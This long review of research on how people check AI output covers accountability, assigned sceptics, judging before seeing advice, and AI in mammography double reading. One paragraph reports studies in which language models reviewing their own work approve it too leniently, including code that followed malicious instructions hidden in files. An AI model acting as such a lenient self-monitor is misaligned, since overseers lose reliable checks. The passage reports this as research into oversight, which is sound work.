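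*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students as well as commercial pilots. Imposed accountability may still work on some people. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The difference may arise because professional pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so another instruction adds little, whereas students in a laboratory have no such habit. Qualified auditors are probably closer to the pilots than to the students.

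The kind of accountability may also matter. Psychologists distinguish accountability for results from accountability for process, which means having to justify how one reached a decision. Many prefer process accountability, because people who answer only for results may become anxious and stick with a failing course of action. A certifier who only signs for a lease list answers for the result. A firm could instead hold the certifier accountable for process by asking which contracts they opened and why.

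Such questions may have only a small effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people learned to make judgements from several cues, and some had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. Having to justify their judgements made people less confident but no more accurate. The tasks did not involve AI, and participants could not resolve their doubts by looking up a contract, as a less confident office worker might.

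Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes decide less well when they anticipate what a third party wants. For example, an auditor whose manager is known to dislike long lists has a reason to stop looking for more items to include.

Even when accountability works, it mainly makes people try harder, which can't make up for missing knowledge. A firm whose operators know the subject but hurry could reasonably try accountability first, because it costs much less than adding a second person.

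### Telling the checker that a draft came from AI

A certifier may check a draft differently after learning that a language model produced it. The available evidence on this is indirect and mixed.

Some experiments have tested warnings about AI errors. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) randomly assigned some participants to receive a warning before they judged 18 answers, of which six were genuine, six had minor fabrications and six had major ones. Kelley and colleagues list warnings among several proposed aids to checking that have often improved measures such as the rate of error detection. But a warning that AI makes mistakes gives the checker more information than just being told that a draft came from AI.

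Just knowing that an AI was involved could even make people less critical. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes an experiment in which people who merely believed that their partner was an AI conformed to it more. The effect may depend on the task, since people are likely to trust software more with a visual measurement than with a legal judgement. A certifier who thinks that language models read contracts more reliably than junior auditors might check the list less carefully after learning that a model had drawn it up.

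Specific instructions are probably more useful than a general label. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. For the lease list, the operator could write that the tool searched only for contracts with "lease" in the title and that nobody has read the other 169. The certifier would then know where to look, which they wouldn't from a label like "produced with AI".

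Firms also can't rely on operators to volunteer the information. Wei and colleagues found that people's willingness to disclose AI use often had little to do with how much they felt the work was theirs, and depended more on community norms and fear of losing credit. In an earlier experiment on postcards, described in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt little ownership of messages written entirely by AI but did not name the AI as the author. An operator could leave out the tool's role without meaning to deceive anyone.

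### Language models that review their own work

Researchers have been able to run the missing experiment on AI models because they can show a model the same output as either its own work or someone else's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action.

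*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), however, points out that early measures of self-preference did not separate bias from quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models showed little or no resistance to corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed that the corrections were right. The bias may be greatest when quality is a matter of opinion or the model has no outside evidence.

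*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separately tested two possible advantages of an outside reviewer, working outside the original conversation and being a different model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the pieces did slightly, but not significantly, better in a new conversation than in the original one. A strong model from another company was not significantly better than the first model in a new conversation, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each model caught 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the first model in new conversations.

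This fits the calculation that a second checker helps most when the two checkers notice different things. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than one review by each model, so part of the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. A weaker outside model did no better than the original model in a new conversation.

Using an outside model does not guarantee a good check either. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to a stricter test. The best setting still accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes, though for 32 of the 55, the stricter test may have checked for something the original request did not require. The largest model accepted 67 per cent of the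 wrong changes at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, so putting more effort into a single review can also help considerably.

These results suggest hypotheses about people, but those hypotheses still need to be tested. A model in a new conversation has the same training as before, so it is more like the same auditor with no memory of the morning's work than like a colleague. Two auditors have different training and experience, but they may share a deadline, and one may control the other's promotion. The biases may also work differently in models and people. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something did little by itself, whereas Trouche and colleagues changed people's judgements just by telling them which answer was theirs.

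## Assigned enthusiasts and sceptics in organisations

An organisation that wants AI output judged more strictly can pick a reviewer who did not write the prompt. It can go further by making one employee responsible for promoting the tool and another for doubting it. Management researchers have studied assigned sceptics for about fifty years, but they mostly measured the quality of group decisions, not the number of errors caught.

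### Five arrangements

An AI champion promotes a tool and helps colleagues use it. In the lease example, the champion runs the tool, and a reviewer with no part in promoting it acts as certifier. A devil's advocate is a team member whom the leader tells to argue against the team's conclusion. A red team attacks a plan or system as an opponent would, for instance by giving the lease tool contracts that create leases without using the word "lease". The roles can also rotate, so that an auditor who runs the tool in March certifies a colleague's list in April. Alternatively, the organisation can have one person do the work and require them to record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

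Organisations vary the details, but typical versions look like this:

| Arrangement | Who runs the tool | Who may block its output | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion and reviewer | The champion | The reviewer | The champion to the head of the business unit, the reviewer to a quality or risk manager |
| Devil's advocate | Another team member | The team leader, after hearing the advocate | Everyone to the team leader |
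| Red team | The red team during tests, ordinary staff afterwards | The senior manager who ordered the tests | The red team to that senior manager, staff to their own managers |
| Rotating roles | This month's operator | This month's certifier | Both to the same manager |
| Own judgement first | The one person responsible | The same person | Their usual manager |

Only the champion's reviewer and the rotating certifier provide separation of duties for every output. The reviewer is the more independent of the two because they answer to a different manager, much as a bank's risk specialists do. A devil's advocate can object, but the team leader may overrule them. A red team tests the tool rather than each list, so its work is closer to tool validation.

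The power to block an AI's output does little good if using it takes too much work. The consultancy BCG warns that reviewers often have to complete tedious paperwork to justify an objection, and that some organisations may require staff to accept the output. BCG's warning comes from consulting work, but an experiment supports the general point. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through.

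### Assigned and sincere disagreement

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to reach a business decision. Under consensus, members discuss the problem until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, some members criticise the proposed plan without having to offer another. Under dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

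Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to look for the reason. Groups that used either conflict method outperformed the average of their own members, but consensus groups did not. Organised conflict apparently helped groups use abilities that some members already had.

Later studies disagree about which conflict method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports on a business game played by students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry gave them the best long-term position, and they were more satisfied with it than with the other two methods. Fjermestad (2019), in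 *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. He observed that the experiments lacked managers in a leading role, so they can't show how a real boss would treat an appointed critic.

These studies are only indirect evidence on checking, because a group can write an excellent strategy and still overlook a wrong figure. However, Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research showed both methods improved on approaches that relied on an expert without organised conflict. A team that politely discusses a finished answer from an AI tool is in much the same position as a group relying on such an expert.

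Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigned disagreement works as well as real disagreement. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All favoured a low sum. Each then read messages that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three colleagues. In some groups, one colleague argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases.

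Participants who faced sincere dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first advocate agreed with the assigned arguments and that the second disagreed, but did not know the third's views. They discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three advocates, including the one who openly agreed with the arguments but whom the experimenter had asked to play the role.

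Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone who is playing a role, because they can't change that person's mind. This matters most for questions of judgement, such as whether a company will extend a lease, and less where the critic can point to proof. If a devil's advocate finds a clause in the warehousing agreement that gives the company sole use of the building, the list is wrong whether or not the advocate was sincere. Nemeth mentions red teaming as another form of role-play, but a red team can also produce proof, such as a contract that the tool misread. Research seems to be lacking on whether red teams improve everyday checking of AI output.

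The experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey is closer to the task of checking because it measured what information people looked for. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported their preference, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. An audit firm might therefore get a more thorough search of the contracts by choosing a certifier who already doubts the tool than by telling an enthusiast to act doubtful.

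### Whether sceptics catch more errors

Beck and colleagues tested whether people who doubt AI are better at finding its errors. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers counted only each participant's last seven answers. They had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier, so that the survey would not influence their answers.

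Participants with less favourable views of AI missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more correct figures. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, so a firm that appoints checkers without asking about their views of AI may get rather trusting ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

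The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on how often the supposed AI was wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. Suppose a sceptic catches 80 per cent of errors and rejects 15 per cent of correct answers, while an enthusiast catches 60 per cent and rejects 5 per cent. When four of seven answers are wrong, the sceptic averages 1.25 mistakes and the enthusiast 1.75. But when 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the sceptic makes about 153 mistakes and the enthusiast about 68. The sceptic then misses ten fewer errors but rejects 95 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least nine or ten times as much harm as a needless rejection.

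A needless rejection may waste only the time it takes to recheck a contract. But if the sceptic replaces the tool's correct answer with a wrong one, the finished work contains an error. This can happen often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they introduced errors more than twice as often as they removed them.

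These participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. More detailed displays of the AI's advice made people follow it more often without making them noticeably better at spotting when it was wrong. Similarly, appointing someone as a sceptic might make them reject more output without making them better at telling which output is wrong.

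Scepticism does not make up for missing knowledge either. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82 per cent of figures with a misspelling or a made-up number, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for measuring emissions. In one table, the figure was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly.

Other studies find a weaker or less consistent link between attitude and behaviour. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who thought they detected deception better than the AI departed further from its predictions (a modest correlation of 0.34). *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no consistent relation between attitudes to AI and the ability to recognise AI-written text, though this is a different skill from finding errors. People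 may also distrust a tool and still do what it suggests. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

People may also reject good advice to protect their image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85 per cent accurate. Concern about how they looked to others made them follow the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though the answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time. An official sceptic may feel a similar pressure to reject good recommendations, because the role can seem unnecessary if they approve everything.

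The attitudes in these studies were the participants' own, so the studies can't show what happens when a manager assigns someone the role of sceptic. A firm can still check whether its reviewers accept or reject too much. BCG recommends comparing reviewers' rejection rate with the tool's error rate in testing. If the tool was wrong 20 per cent of the time and reviewers reject 5 per cent of its output, they are probably missing errors. By the same reasoning, reviewers who reject 20 per cent of the output of a tool that errs 5 per cent of the time are probably rejecting a lot of sound work.

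### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The main alternative to adding a second person is to require the operator to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. The argument for this is based on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing a suggested number and background information. Their estimates were, on average, 68 per cent of the way from the suggested number to the true value when they saw the number last, and 51 per cent when they saw it first. The number did not come from an AI, but an AI's answer could plausibly have the same effect.

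*From Tool to Teammate* reports a medical trial that compared the two orders and found no statistically significant difference. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to consult a language model either as a first opinion or as a second opinion, after diagnosing the case with conventional resources. The model had been customised to work with clinicians and to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than the other group did with conventional resources alone. The other group's scores rose by 6.8 points after they saw the AI's opinion. If anything, the results favoured seeing the AI's opinion first.

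One reason may be that people are reluctant to change their minds once they have committed to a judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Judging first thus seems to protect people from bad advice but also to make them reject much good advice.

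Berger and colleagues propose bringing in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. The first person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, the organisation accepts their answer, and if they don't, the second person arbitrates. In simulations that combined recorded judgements, this method was more accurate in all ten sets than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

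The gain came from how the second person settled disagreements between the first person and the AI. The AI disagreed with the first person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People who received the AI's advice ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 cases. The second person got about 21 right, siding with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and against it in 47 per cent of those where it was wrong.

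The method has weaknesses as a safeguard. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, partly because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. If the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, nobody reviews the case. The second person had to step in for 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The simulated arbitrators judged the cases without knowing there was a dispute, whereas a real arbitrator might defer to a senior colleague or to the software. Every decision also had only two possible answers, whereas a summary of 200 contracts could be written in many ways.

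Recording a judgement first also takes time, so the auditor could read only a sample of the 200 contracts, record which ones contain leases, and then open the tool's list to compare. This might show that the auditor and the tool differ on what counts as a lease, though it would not find every omission.

### Other prompts to think

Software can also interrupt the operator with a question about the AI's work. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which these interruptions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its advice did, although people found the most effective ones frustrating.

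Ghosh and colleagues then tested two of these interruptions on AI-assisted writing. They randomly assigned 214 people to four versions of the same software. Each participant received an AI-written plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One version of the software included a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another included a prompt to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. The third included both, and the fourth included neither. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers recorded whether they had correctly recognised if each draft contained an error.

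Participants who considered the AI's assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts. On both measures, they did significantly better than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly better than those who saw no question. The abstract nevertheless says that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". The experiment therefore gives more support for choosing the assumptions question over the "what if" question than for asking a question at all.

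A further regression, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, associated the assumptions question with 55 per cent lower odds of accurate feedback than no question. But it also reversed the order of all four versions, and it made the tasks with errors look easier when the raw results showed they were harder. The analysis may have coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round, in which case it would favour the assumptions question. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

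Participants rated the version with both questions as the most helpful, though it did not significantly improve accuracy. A firm that chooses prompts by asking staff which they like could easily pick an ineffective one, so it should instead test whether the prompts help staff catch planted errors.

### Fixed or rotating roles

No published experiment appears to compare fixed and rotating certifiers of AI output, so the choice depends on evidence about related problems. A permanent certifier with a separate manager is more independent at first, but may grow friendly with the operators or come to depend on the tool's success. Rotation avoids this, but a certifier who rejects a colleague's list in April may have their own list judged by that colleague in May, which gives both a reason to be lenient. Assigning certifiers from another team would reduce this problem.

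Differences in skill are a reason to make the role more permanent, at least for settling disputes. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, a strong second person raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 percentage points over ordinary AI advice, depending on the first person's ability. A weak one lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points. A rota that includes everyone will sometimes give the deciding vote to the weakest member. Experience may also protect against the tool's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, with and without AI, and found that the more experienced relied less on its suggestions.

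But subject knowledge does not guarantee good use of an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that were better at answering questions were no better at deciding when to take an AI's advice. Rotation could let more staff practise making that decision and help them keep the checking skills that Gan and Gan's model predicts they will lose.

Rotation may also reduce resentment. Nemeth notes that groups want the benefits of dissent without the dislike it creates, and in the 1986 experiment, people were happier in groups without organised conflict. If one auditor has to object to everybody's work, colleagues may start to avoid that person or dismiss the objections as part of the job. Taking turns makes objecting less personal but more obviously a role, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people then take the objections less seriously.

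A large firm could rotate the work among a small group of experienced certifiers who report to someone other than the operators' manager. This would limit both attachment and resentment without handing the decision to a beginner. A small firm without enough qualified people for a rota could keep one certifier and use planted errors and sound cases to check whether that person has become too lenient or too strict.

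## Medical image reading with AI and a second reader

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how separate checkers work in practice. European programmes routinely have two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and biopsies later show which of the women they recalled had cancer. Several programmes have also tested giving part of the work to AI.

### How double reading works

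*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at a Stockholm hospital that follows the Swedish national guidelines. Staff take two images of each breast. Two radiologists then read the images without seeing each other's verdict, and each marks the examination as normal or abnormal. If both choose normal, the woman receives a letter with the result. If either chooses abnormal, two radiologists, who may or may not be the original readers, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. A recalled woman has further imaging and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a biopsy.

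In Swedish hospitals, radiologists hold a consensus meeting to discuss cases that the first two readers disagreed on and cases that both marked as abnormal, whereas arbitration settles only disagreements. Neither of the first two readers approves the other's work, and an examination skips the meeting only if both have independently judged it normal.

The consensus meeting also limits the false alarms that build up when either reader can flag an examination. Among the 55,581 women in Dembrower and colleagues' study, at least one of the two radiologists marked 4,104 examinations as abnormal. The meetings recalled 1,629 of these women, of whom 250 had cancer.

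### Three places for AI

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) distinguish three ways to use AI in this procedure: to advise a radiologist who is reading the images, to replace one of the two readers, or to sort examinations by risk. The software runs automatically on every image, so nobody writes a prompt. Managers make some of the operator's usual choices when they decide how suspicious an image must look before the AI flags it.

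| Place of the AI | Operator | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a reader | The radiologist who accepts or rejects its marks | The same radiologist, unless a second person also reads the images |
| One of two readers | Nobody for the individual case; managers set the threshold | The human reader for a normal result, the consensus meeting for a flagged case |
| Sorter of cases | Managers set the cut-offs; radiologists use the scores | One radiologist for lower-risk cases, two for high-risk ones |

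One person is fully responsible for both reading the images and checking the AI only when the AI advises a single reader. When the AI is one of two readers, the radiologist usually judges the images without seeing its verdict, so a normal result rests on the radiologist's own reading rather than on approval of the AI's.

### One reader with an adviser

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

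| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow wrong advice that made a case look more serious than it was.

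These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. The AI was simulated, and Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists received advice on every mammogram, so the experiment compared only right advice with wrong advice, and some of the roughly 80 per cent accuracy may have come from following the right advice. The experiment also had no second reader, so it can't show how many of the errors another person would have caught.

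In a later experiment with commercial software, the main danger was omission errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. For these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. But they did better with AI on healthy images that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39 per cent of them compared with 21 per cent without it.

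Inexperienced readers may be vulnerable to false marks too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Ten of the scans contained false AI findings. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of these findings without AI, but in only seven with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 either way. But the AI also helped the least experienced radiologists, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

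Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Holding someone responsible for a result can therefore give them a reason to agree with the software.

A second reader gives limited protection if both readers see the same advice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had radiologists double-read mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first unaided and six weeks later with AI. The second reader never saw the first reader's verdict, but in the AI round both saw the AI's. After consensus meetings, the radiologists had found 307 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found unaided and detected 16 they had previously missed.

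The advice still made the radiologists better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They cleared 326 of the healthy women with AI and 255 without it, and their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.75. But they also became readier to clear a case. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged fewer cases than the radiologists did in a set where half the women had cancer. The drop in cancers detected might be smaller in a real screening programme.

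### AI as one of two readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram independently, and the radiologists did not see the AI's verdict at this stage. If any of the three judged a mammogram abnormal, the case went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks. Because all three had read every case, the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

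| First readers | Cases sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found | First readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 111,162 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 55,581 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 0 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 111,162 |

In a study by Dembrower and colleagues, replacing one of two radiologists with AI halved radiologists' initial readings. The radiologist and AI together found 11 more cancers than the two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls, but 21 per cent more cases went to a consensus discussion. They argue that the time saved would be considerable even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading. The study can't show how many cancers all the readers missed, because women whom every reader cleared had no biopsy.

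The consensus radiologists apparently gave more weight to a colleague's flag than to the AI's. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives the figures for cases that only one reader flagged. The AI alone flagged 1,898 cases, of which the consensus radiologists recalled 87 (4.6 per cent), and 19 of those women had cancer, about one in five. The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 cases, of which the consensus radiologists recalled 160 (15.5 per cent), but only eight of those women had cancer, or one in 20. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports similar recall rates from a later analysis of the trial.

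Dembrower and colleagues suggest that when only the AI had flagged a case, the meeting was more likely to dismiss it because its members knew that two human readers had seen nothing suspicious. The meeting may therefore have dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. An organisation that uses arbitration should check whether its arbitrators judge the case or the reputation of whoever flagged it.

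Other studies also suggest that replacing a reader with AI creates more disagreements to settle. Marinovich and colleagues (2023) evaluated AI as an independent reader in a large cohort of screened women. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They report that first readings by people halved but total human readings fell by only 41 per cent, and that arbitration rose by 11 per cent unless the programme adjusted the AI's threshold in advance. Their figures call for some caution, because they also put the rise in arbitration in ScreenTrustCAD at 38 per cent, whereas the trial's own data give 21 per cent.

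A simulation based on 122,969 past examinations, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, found a similar rise in consensus cases, from 8.8 to 10.4 per cent of examinations. Recalls fell from 3.2 to 2.7 per cent, but the number of cancers found also fell, from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000 examinations. Results from routine use have been more favourable. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that when AI fully replaced one radiologist, Dembrower's team found more cancers and recalled fewer women but, as in the simulation, had more consensus discussions.

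### AI as a sorter of cases

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7 per cent of the total.

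The AI also acted as an adviser. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they chose to reveal them, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their own reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores because they hoped this would make radiologists less likely to recall low-risk women or overlook cancer in high-risk ones.

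Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the number of interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts in this table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
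|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by people | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance for judging the method no worse. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

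MASAI makes a strong case for reserving second readers for the cases most likely to need them. It does not show that a second reader adds nothing in the other cases, because the AI group's radiologists also had scores and marks that the other group lacked. These may have more than made up for the missing second reader. The method is weakest for a cancer that the AI scores as low-risk, because only one radiologist sees the image and that person already knows the reassuring score.

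### Testing the second reader or testing the AI

A review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, AI-STREAM, but advised against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Only some of the comparisons help evaluate the separation of operator and certifier, because testing it requires keeping the AI's role the same and varying whether another person checks.

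ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to measuring what each radiologist adds when AI is also reading. Adding a second radiologist to AI and one radiologist found eight more cancers and led to 160 more recalls. This took another 55,581 readings, or about 6,900 for each extra cancer. Adding the first radiologist to AI alone found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 readings, but led to 695 more recalls. These are estimates, because the radiologists at the consensus meetings knew all three verdicts and might have decided differently if they had known fewer.

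*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, describes an older trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008) that compared one reader using software with two readers without it on 28,204 women. The single reader found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the pair found 7.06, a difference of about one cancer in the whole trial. The single reader recalled 3.9 per cent of women, while the pair recalled 3.4 per cent, or about 140 fewer. The software predates modern AI, so the comparison may come out differently now.

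Other comparisons test only the effect of adding AI. In AI-STREAM, readers in a single-reading programme found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, a screening service added AI after ordinary double reading and found 24 more cancers, with 70 more recalls. Both results favour using AI, but neither shows whether its user needs a separate certifier. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment varied only whether the advice was correct. MASAI changed both the number of readers and the AI support they received, so it can't separate the two effects.

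### How second readers treat an AI's opinion

Sossavi and colleagues studied the certifier's behaviour more directly by keeping the second reader human and varying whether the first was a person or an AI. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system made the first readings. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with a first reader's marks visible and made the final decision. The researchers randomly chose whether each case came with marks from the AI or a person, and whether to reveal which.

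Second readers improved considerably on the AI's readings but hardly at all on those of other radiologists. When the AI read first, the share of correct decisions rose from 74.0 per cent for the AI alone to 80.8 per cent after the second reading. When a radiologist read first, it rose from 84.5 to 85.0 per cent.

The researchers then compared first opinions that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14), mainly because second readers were better at rejecting its false alarms. They had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, which probably helped them see where to be suspicious.

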